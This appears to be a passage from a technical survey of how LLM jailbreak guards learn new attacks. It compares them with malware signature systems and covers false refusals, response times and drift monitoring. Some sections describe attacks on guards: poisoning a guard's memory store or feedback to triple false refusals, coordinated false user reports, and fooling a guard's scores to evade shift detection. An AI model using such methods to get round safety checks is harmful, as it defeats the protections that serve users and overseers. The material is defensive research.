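Membrane refused more harmless prompts as it learned. In the live tests, which exposed it to a type of jailbreak missing from its store, false refusals rose on 11 of the 12 streams of prompts. The largest increase was for persuasion attacks on AI agents, where the false refusal rate rose from 5.1% to 17.0% while the attack success rate fell by more than half.

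If both changes carried over to the service in the example, the guard would stop 394 more attacks a day and refuse about 119,000 more harmless prompts, or roughly 300 for each extra attack stopped. The increase in refusals would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, because the harmless tasks in the test were counterparts of harmful ones.

Choi and colleagues argue that learning during use only moved a guard with few examples towards the balance it would have had if it had started with more. Their HarmBench figures support this. Averaged over the six types of jailbreak, false refusals rose from 3.4% to 4.5%, close to the 4.3% of a guard that started with the full set of examples. On AgentHarm, they rose from 6.4% to 13.8%, well above the 10.1% of the guard that started with the full set. Learning during use therefore seems to have added some false refusals on AgentHarm that starting with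 more examples would not have.

Two earlier guards for agents, AGrail and GuardAgent, did worse. Both have memory stores, but neither pairs attacks with similar harmless cases. In the same AgentHarm tests, AGrail refused 27.8% to 32.4% of harmless tasks and GuardAgent refused 52.3% to 53.4%. Choi and colleagues attribute such refusals to storing only attacks or rules for refusing.

A memory store can't fully explain these refusals. TrustAgent, which has no memory store, refused 73% to 85% of the same harmless tasks, while RAD, which retrieves past attacks, refused fewer than 5% of harmless prompts on HarmBench. How a guard decides what to refuse may matter as much as what it stores.

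### How pairing helps, and what it leaves unsolved

Membrane's pairs of harmful and harmless prompts are meant to help it identify what makes a prompt harmful. In the pirate example, the role-play is acceptable, but the weapon makes the prompt harmful.

Choi and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the system. The percentages in the table are averaged over plain requests and the six types of jailbreak, and they come from a different version of Membrane than the 11.2% and 3.9% above.

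| Version of Membrane | HarmBench: attacks let through | HarmBench: false refusals | AgentHarm: attacks let through | AgentHarm: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9.1 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 6.3 |
| Without conditions for blocking and allowing | 10.2 | 5.8 | 19.4 | 20.5 |
| Without learning from pairs | 12.3 | 15.3 | 28.3 | 26.2 |

Without the pairs, false refusals increased more than fourfold on both benchmarks, and the guard also let through more attacks. The pairs therefore helped the guard distinguish attacks from harmless requests, rather than just making it refuse less often.

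A second experiment on AgentHarm added the system's parts one at a time. The guard refused 14.3% of harmless tasks with no memory and 27.3% when it could retrieve descriptions of attacks. With conditions for blocking and allowing added, but no pairs to learn them from, the rate was 29.3%. It fell to 13.2% once Membrane learned from pairs. Giving entries a place for exceptions helped little until real harmless cases supplied them.

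Pairing doesn't remove false refusals, however. Choi and colleagues also tested Membrane on harmless prompts that other researchers had written to look harmful. The memory cut false refusals from 16.0% to 9.1% on the XSTest set and from 56.9% to 33.5% on the more difficult OR-Bench-Hard. Llama Guard 3, a fine-tuned guard without a memory store, refused only 18.7% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, but it also blocked fewer of the plainly harmful prompts in XSTest (82.0%, compared with 89.7% for Membrane).

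These results also explain why Membrane's HarmBench figures look so much better. A language model wrote the harmless counterparts for HarmBench. Three of the paper's authors rated how harmful a sample of 100 looked, and the average was 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5. The low refusal rates on HarmBench were therefore measured mostly on requests that hardly looked suspicious.

Pairing also requires a suitable harmless counterpart for each attack, and one counterpart can't represent every innocent use of a tactic. Pairing doesn't help when people with harmful and harmless aims make the same request, as a criminal and a penetration tester might.

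The fine-tuned guards that Choi and colleagues tested on missing types of jailbreak had even more false refusals. On average, they refused 52.5% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 94.1% of those in OR-Bench-Hard. A new memory entry affects only the prompts that retrieve it, and a person can read and delete it, whereas fine-tuning can change the guard's judgement of every prompt.

### Teaching a signature learner the wrong thing

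A detector that learns from attacks is learning from material that attackers wrote. They can deliberately feed it misleading material, which is called *poisoning*. *Paragraph*, a 2006 paper by Newsome, Karp and Song, showed how poisoning could defeat systems that generated signatures for worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves.

The attacker in their study puts decoys in the worm, like those in the later proof by Venkataraman and colleagues. Once the signature includes the decoys, new copies of the worm leave some of them out and no longer match. The attacker doesn't need to get anything mislabelled for this to work.

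Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers. A program that learned signatures could stop an ordinary polymorphic worm once it had infected about 0.5% of them. When the worm included misleading features, it reached 33%, even though the researchers assumed that every new signature reached all computers instantly.

Learners that weigh many features, as spam filters do, resisted this method but had a different weakness. If the worm copied features from some kind of legitimate traffic, the learner might have to either miss the worm or block that traffic too. An attacker could choose which legitimate traffic to get blocked, and so use the defence to deny service to the users it protects.

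Deliberate mislabelling was easier to prevent, because a defender could run a suspicious sample and watch whether it took over a program. Newsome and colleagues considered this check reliable. Guard models have no equally reliable check, because a person or another model has to judge whether a prompt was an attack.

### Poisoning Membrane's store

Choi and colleagues tested Membrane against two kinds of attacker. One controlled the feedback that Membrane learned from but couldn't see inside the system. The other could write entries directly into the store, which in practice would require breaking into it. The attackers tried to make the guard either refuse harmless prompts or accept harmful ones.

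The table shows how often the guard refused harmless prompts when the attacker wanted refusals, at two rates of poisoning.

| Attacker | No poisoning | 10% poisoning | 20% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the feedback | 10.8% | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| Writes entries directly | 10.8% | 22.1% | 32.1% |
| Writes entries directly, but Membrane gives them little weight | 10.8% | 10.0% | 10.8% |

An attacker with direct access to the store could thus triple the false refusal rate, just as an attacker could make the signature learners block legitimate users. Getting harmful prompts accepted was much harder, with an attack success rate that never exceeded 2.5%, compared with 2.1% for a clean store. The guard treats entries as information to consider, not as orders, and Membrane's critic removed a third or more of the poisoned entries retrieved.

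The last row shows the effect of weighting entries by origin. Membrane ranks entries by similarity score multiplied by a weight, which is normally 1. Choi and colleagues gave entries of unverified origin a weight of 0.1. None of the planted entries then reached the guard, because even an entry that perfectly matches a prompt scores only 0.1 at that weight, while a trusted entry with a cosine similarity of 0 scores 0.5.

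At this setting, giving an entry low weight has the same effect as excluding it, so even a genuine entry of unverified origin would be useless until somebody checked it. Membrane also gives full weight to entries from its own learning process, so the weighting doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the feedback unless the defender checks those entries too.

### When users report mistakes wrongly

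Feedback can be wrong even without an attacker. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for AI agents that learns from users' reports of its mistakes. The guard turns the reports into general rules, and adds narrower ones where similar cases have different correct answers. Kim and colleagues tested it on privacy decisions and harmful tasks for agents. To simulate unreliable users, they reversed the label on a random 10% or 20% of reports.

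The table gives average F1 scores out of 100 at the end of each test. Here F1 is averaged over the decisions to allow and to refuse, so the scores aren't comparable with Membrane's.

| Guard | What it learns from reports | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| AGrail | A checklist | 85.7 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| Synapse | Individual past cases | 89.1 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
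| ReasoningBank | General rules | 93.6 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| LiSA | General and local rules | 96.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |

With correct labels, ReasoningBank, which stores general rules, outperformed Synapse, which stores individual cases. With 20% of labels wrong, ReasoningBank lost 7.9 points and fell below Synapse, which lost 2.8. Broad entries are riskier when the defender can't trust the labels, because a general rule based on a wrong label can affect many more decisions than a single mislabeled case, which affects only similar ones.

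LiSA lost 4.5 points, largely because it doesn't use a general rule until enough reports support it. It estimates how reliable the rule is and uses a cautious lower limit, which the true reliability has a 95% chance of exceeding. For a rule with *s* supporting reports and none against it, that limit is

0.05^(1/(*s* + 1)).

One supporting report gives a rule 0.22, four give it 0.549 and five give it 0.61. LiSA requires 0.55, so a rule needs five supporting reports, or about seven if one report opposes it. When Kim and colleagues removed this requirement, LiSA's score with 20% of labels wrong fell from 91.7 to 85.4. When they judged rules only by the share of reports in support, the score was 88.3, because this method treated a rule with one supporting report as being as reliable as a rule with many.

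Kim and colleagues assumed in their test that errors were random and independent. If each report has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that five are all wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But an attacker with five accounts could deliberately submit five matching false reports. The researchers acknowledge that real reports may be systematically wrong, and they didn't test LiSA against coordinated false reports.

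## Update speed: new variants against new entries

A guard that waits for five reports before it relies on a rule, as LiSA does, is harder to mislead but slower to respond to a new attack. The delay matters more when the attack spreads quickly. Even a detector with a low coverage ceiling can stop most uses of an attack if defenders add an entry for it before most attackers have tried it.

The *exposure window* is the time between the first use of a new attack and the moment when users have protection against it:

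exposure window = time to notice the attack + time to produce an entry + time to test it + time to release it.

Published figures often cover only some of these four parts, which makes defences look faster than they are.

### How much new malware appears

The number of unique malicious programs rose from less than one million in 2008 to more than one billion in 2014, according to antivirus companies' figures cited in *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018). If the growth rate was constant, the number doubled about every seven months.

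Growth since then seems to have been much slower. *Malware*, a statistics page by the testing institute AV-TEST, puts the number of new malicious or unwanted programs at more than 450,000 a day. AV-TEST gave the same figure in April 2022, so it may be a rounded number that the institute rarely revises. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, up 7% from the year before.

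These figures all count files, and one polymorphic virus can produce thousands of different files. They therefore measure how many exact signatures a defender would need, not how many new attacks people invent.

### Files that attackers use only once

About 96% of the malware files that Windows Defender detected and blocked appeared once, on a single computer, according to Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017). In Verizon's 2015 report on data breaches, 70% to 90% of malware samples were unique to one organisation (Palo Alto Networks' *2015 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)*).

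An exact signature for a file that appears only once protects nobody, even if the company releases it within a second, because the only computer that will ever receive the file already has it. To stop such a file, a scanner needs a broader signature that already covers it, or a method such as heuristics that works without a signature. Windows Defender must have used something of this kind on most of the 96%, since it blocked them on their only appearance.

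However, single-use files can make up most malware files but only a small share of attacks. Suppose that 96 malware files each reach one computer and four others each reach 1,000. The single-use files are 96% of the total but account for only 96 of the 4,096 encounters, or about 2%. If the company adds a signature for each file right after it first appears, it can stop 3,996 encounters, or about 98%. Fast updates therefore help against malware that spreads widely, but not against malware that an attacker builds for one target.

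A defender can't solve the problem by blocking every unfamiliar file. In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, Li, Roundy and colleagues examined program files from 100 million computers over a year and found that 94% were on only one machine. Among these single-machine files, harmless ones outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1, so a scanner that blocked every such file would be right about one time in 81.

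For many files, nobody ever finds out whether they are harmful. *Exploring the Long Tail* studied seven months of software downloads and found that more than 83% of the files still had no reliable label two years after they first appeared. More than 69% of the machines in the study had downloaded at least one of these files. If any of the files were malicious, the exposure window never closed, because the defender never identified them as malicious.

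Prompts probably vary even more than files, since two people rarely type the same long text. An attacker can also have a language model reword a jailbreak before every attempt, so no wording is used twice. A stored example then helps only if it also covers the next wording.

### How cloud lookups shortened the window

With cloud lookups, computers no longer had to wait to download each new signature. Windows Defender used these lookups for only about 3% of cases, or two to three billion a day, and settled the rest on the user's machine, according to an ITWeb account of Microsoft's service.

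Speed mattered because, by Microsoft's estimate, new malware took an average of four hours to achieve its goal. Microsoft describes a case from April 2017 in which a customer downloaded a new variant of Spora, a ransomware program that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Windows Defender had no signature for the file but classed it as suspicious, so it locked the file and queried the cloud at 03:53:21. The upload finished two seconds later. By 03:53:28 a classifier had estimated a more than 95% chance that the file was malicious, and the cloud service had created a signature and sent it back. One second later, the scanner reported that the malware had been removed.

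The process took eight seconds, and the file stayed locked in the meantime, so the first customer was safe too. By default, Windows Defender waited up to ten seconds for an answer before it let a suspicious file run, and an administrator could extend the wait to a minute.

A second case, from October 2017, went less well. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes the first hours of Bad Rabbit, ransomware that posed as an update to Adobe Flash. At 11:17 a customer in St Petersburg downloaded it, and a classifier gave an 81.6% probability that it was malware. To avoid false alarms, the service blocked only files that scored at least 90%, so the ransomware ran. The service then ran its own copy on an isolated machine and recorded what it did. With that evidence, a classifier raised the probability to 90.7%. Nine customers had already run the ransomware by 11:31, when the service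 blocked it for the next customer who downloaded it.

Both cases show that by 2017 a company could produce and release a signature within seconds or minutes, with no analyst involved. Microsoft chose them to publicise its product, so the response times are probably not typical.

### Rules first, retraining later

Updates to guard models are generally slower. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* describes how Cisco combines fast and slow updates. The fast updates use YARA, a tool that antivirus analysts built to identify malware. A YARA rule lists text or byte patterns and the combinations that count as a match, so Cisco is literally applying signatures to prompts.

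Every night, Cisco's system collects the previous day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports. It scores each item on factors such as how dangerous the technique is, how credible the source is and how easy the attack would be to carry out. A language model drafts a report on the high-scoring items, and a human analyst checks it and writes a rule if the attack has a recognisable pattern. If an attack is published just after a collection, the system doesn't pick it up until the next night.

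Cisco tests a new rule on its whole collection of prompts to see which verdicts change. It then tests the rule with the rest of the guard and releases it to customers in stages. The old version stays available, so Cisco can reverse a faulty update quickly.

The process for a retrained model is longer, taking several days to weeks. For part of that time, the new model runs alongside the old one on real traffic but doesn't block anything. The researchers explain that retraining can change a model's verdicts in unexpected places, while the effect of a rule is easier to predict. They intend the rule mainly as a stopgap until the model is ready, and give no figures for how long a rule takes or how many attacks the rules stop.

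### SESG: retraining within a day

Ming and colleagues automated most of the retraining process. Their system, SESG, updates a guard sold by the Chinese company Sangfor. A typical round takes about 16 hours.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| People confirm the threat and gather examples | 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples | 5 hours |
| Software checks the examples and selects the most useful | 3 hours |
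| The guard trains on the new examples and those from earlier rounds | 6 hours |

The system releases the new guard only if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe in detail needed another training stage, which brought the total to 24 hours.

Sangfor's staff had needed 40 to 90 hours per threat and could handle at most three or four a month. From April to June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language. Sangfor's staff then took over.

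The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time it takes to notice a threat. A round starts only once the security team has at least 30 examples, which come from customers, internal testing, research papers and online forums. Ming and colleagues also mention a release review, and it isn't clear whether their figures include it.

The next table compares F1 scores on the six threats. "Best fixed guard" is the highest score on each threat among eight open guards that were not updated. AdaptiveGuard is a guard that updates itself.

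| New threat | Sangfor's guard before SESG | Best fixed guard | AdaptiveGuard | Sangfor's guard after six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 73 | 93 | 94 | 96 |
| Role-play | 84 | 87 | 94 | 98 |
| Mathematical notation | 58 | 78 | 93 | 97 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 22 | 27 | 19 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 89 | 70 | 99 |
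| Help with gambling | 52 | 84 | 86 | 98 |

The comparison favours SESG because Ming and colleagues selected threats that had got past Sangfor's guard, took the test prompts mainly from Sangfor's traffic and trained the guard on each threat. The fixed guards had no such training, and some of their developers may not have wanted them to block claims about territory. The margins were smaller on attacks that the team reproduced from three published papers, where SESG's guard scored 94, 97 and 92, against AdaptiveGuard's 84, 99 and 85.

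The improvement over Sangfor's earlier guard is more convincing, because both versions were tested on the same prompts. The newer version also kept its general ability, scoring about the same or slightly higher on six standard safety tests.

### AdaptiveGuard: learning from one prompt at a time

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to make updates even faster. Their guard is a version of GPT-2, a very small language model by current standards. It compares its internal numbers for each new prompt with the averages for the harmless and harmful prompts it trained on. If the prompt is unusually far from both averages, the guard treats it as a possible new attack and adjusts a small set of added weights, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

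The researchers tested the guard on ten types of jailbreak, adding one attack prompt per update. The guard needed 2 to 38 updates to reach its best detection rate, with a median of 2. AIM and SmartGPT, two attacks that wrap requests in a fixed template, took two updates each. Requests in Base64 or Zulu needed many more. When the researchers ended the updates early, the guard caught 86% of the Base64 attacks, 92% of the Zulu attacks and all the attacks of the other eight types. With the full set of about 50 prompts per type, it caught every attack.

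Each update took 0.6 seconds, so 38 updates would take only 23 seconds of computing. Waiting for the attacks would take much longer, because at ten attempts an hour, 38 prompts take almost four hours to arrive.

The test can't show whether the guard learned to recognise harmful requests in Base64 or simply to block Base64, because the guard learned only from real attacks and the harmless test prompts were in ordinary language. Going by its published accuracy, the detector also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts as unusual. On a service with a million prompts a day, that would be around 35,000, and a guard trained to treat them all as attacks would soon refuse many harmless requests.

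In Ming and colleagues' tests, AdaptiveGuard made the opposite error and never updated itself on either kind of misinformation, because the prompts looked like normal traffic.

### Noticing an attack in live traffic

A defender can also look for changes in traffic as a whole. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored the scores that guards gave to recent prompts. The main method compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with scores from normal traffic and raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two distributions is big enough. For example, if 95% of the normal scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 0.1, the gap at that point is 0.35.

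Leong ran 800 simulations with four guards and five kinds of new prompt. In 86.8% of them, the alarm sounded after the change and stayed silent in a matching run without a change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

In these simulations, the traffic switched completely from harmless prompts to the new ones, most of which were harmful. Real attacks are usually a small part of traffic, so they are much harder to detect. In another simulation, the same method detected attacks reliably only when they made up 20% of traffic, and then took about 365 prompts. A method that adds up small deviations over time detected attacks at 4% of traffic, after about 930 prompts. In the earlier example of a service, one prompt in a thousand is an attack, which is far below 4%.

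Ordinary variety in traffic was also a problem. When Leong mixed in harmless prompts from other sources, such as programming and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%.

The most serious limitation is that an attack can fool the guard into giving it the same score as a harmless prompt, which leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. In a small test with 22 attacks of this kind, monitoring the fooled guard's scores failed in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing its scores with those of a second guard worked better. Large disagreements revealed 37 of 49 successful attacks with one second guard and 46 of 49 with another, though an attacker who knows about both guards can try to fool them together.

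### A new entry compared with retraining

A new entry in a memory store can take effect on the next prompt, as it did in Membrane's live tests, whereas SESG needs at least 16 hours. But an entry affects only the prompts that retrieve it. Retraining can improve the guard's judgement of prompts unlike anything in the store. In RapidResponseBench, the fine-tuned guard held up best when attackers modified their strategies.

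Because retraining has a wider reach, it also needs more testing than an entry does, so the two methods work well together. An entry can cover the known form of an attack within minutes, and retraining can extend protection to its variants a day or a week later. Cisco uses its rules for this quick initial coverage, and a memory store could do the same job with broader entries.

### Ten attempts an hour

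Suppose attackers try a new jailbreak ten times an hour, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of causing harm until the defender responds. If the window lasts *t* hours, there are 10*t* attempts, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^(10*t*).

The table applies this to the response times above. It treats each as the whole window, although most leave out part of it.

| Response time | Example | Attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
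|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Windows Defender and Spora | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| 14 minutes | Windows Defender and Bad Rabbit | 2.3 | 0.02 | 2.3% |
| 16 hours | SESG, typical round | 160 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 24 hours | SESG, with extra training | 240 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 40 hours | Sangfor by hand, fastest | 400 | 4 | 98% |
| 90 hours | Sangfor by hand, slowest | 900 | 9 | 99.99% |
| 1 week | A retrained model at Cisco | 1,680 | 16.8 | Over 99.99% |

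The time it takes to notice an attack can lengthen the window considerably. If Sangfor's team had to find its 30 examples in this traffic and recognised one attempt in ten, it would need 300 attempts, or 30 hours. The window would then be 46 hours with SESG and up to 120 hours by hand, so SESG would shorten the longest window by 62% rather than the 82% implied by the table.

A fast response matters more when an attack is spreading. If attempts start at ten an hour and double every 12 hours, a 16-hour window contains about 260 attempts and a 90-hour window contains about 31,000, which is about 120 times as many in less than six times the time.

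### When one success is enough

For some harms, such as scam messages and help with illegal gambling, the total damage is roughly the number of successes multiplied by the damage each one does. At a steady ten attempts an hour, cutting the window from 90 hours to 16 prevents 82% of the harm, and halving it again would prevent half of what remains.

Other harms need only one success, such as a complete set of instructions for a weapon that the attacker can save and share. For these harms, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success, shown in the last column of the table. Cutting the window from 90 hours to 16 lowers it only from 99.99% to 80%. To get it below 10%, the defender would have to respond within about an hour. Adding an entry afterwards doesn't take back the instructions, although a provider that keeps logs could use the entry to find out who received them.

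If an attacker keeps a jailbreak secret until it matters and then uses it once, the speed of updates makes no difference.

A 14-minute response prevented most of the damage that the Bad Rabbit ransomware could have done across all customers, but nine had already run it, and a single run was enough to harm each of them. Microsoft points out that customers who had chosen a lower threshold could have been protected from the start, but would have had more false alarms.

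Holding a suspicious item until a slower check is complete, as Windows Defender did with Spora, can protect the first target without lowering the threshold. A guard could likewise hold a doubtful answer about weapons. Making users wait would be hard to justify for every prompt but might be acceptable for the few that come close to the most dangerous subjects. The slower check would still have to recognise an attack that nobody had stored.
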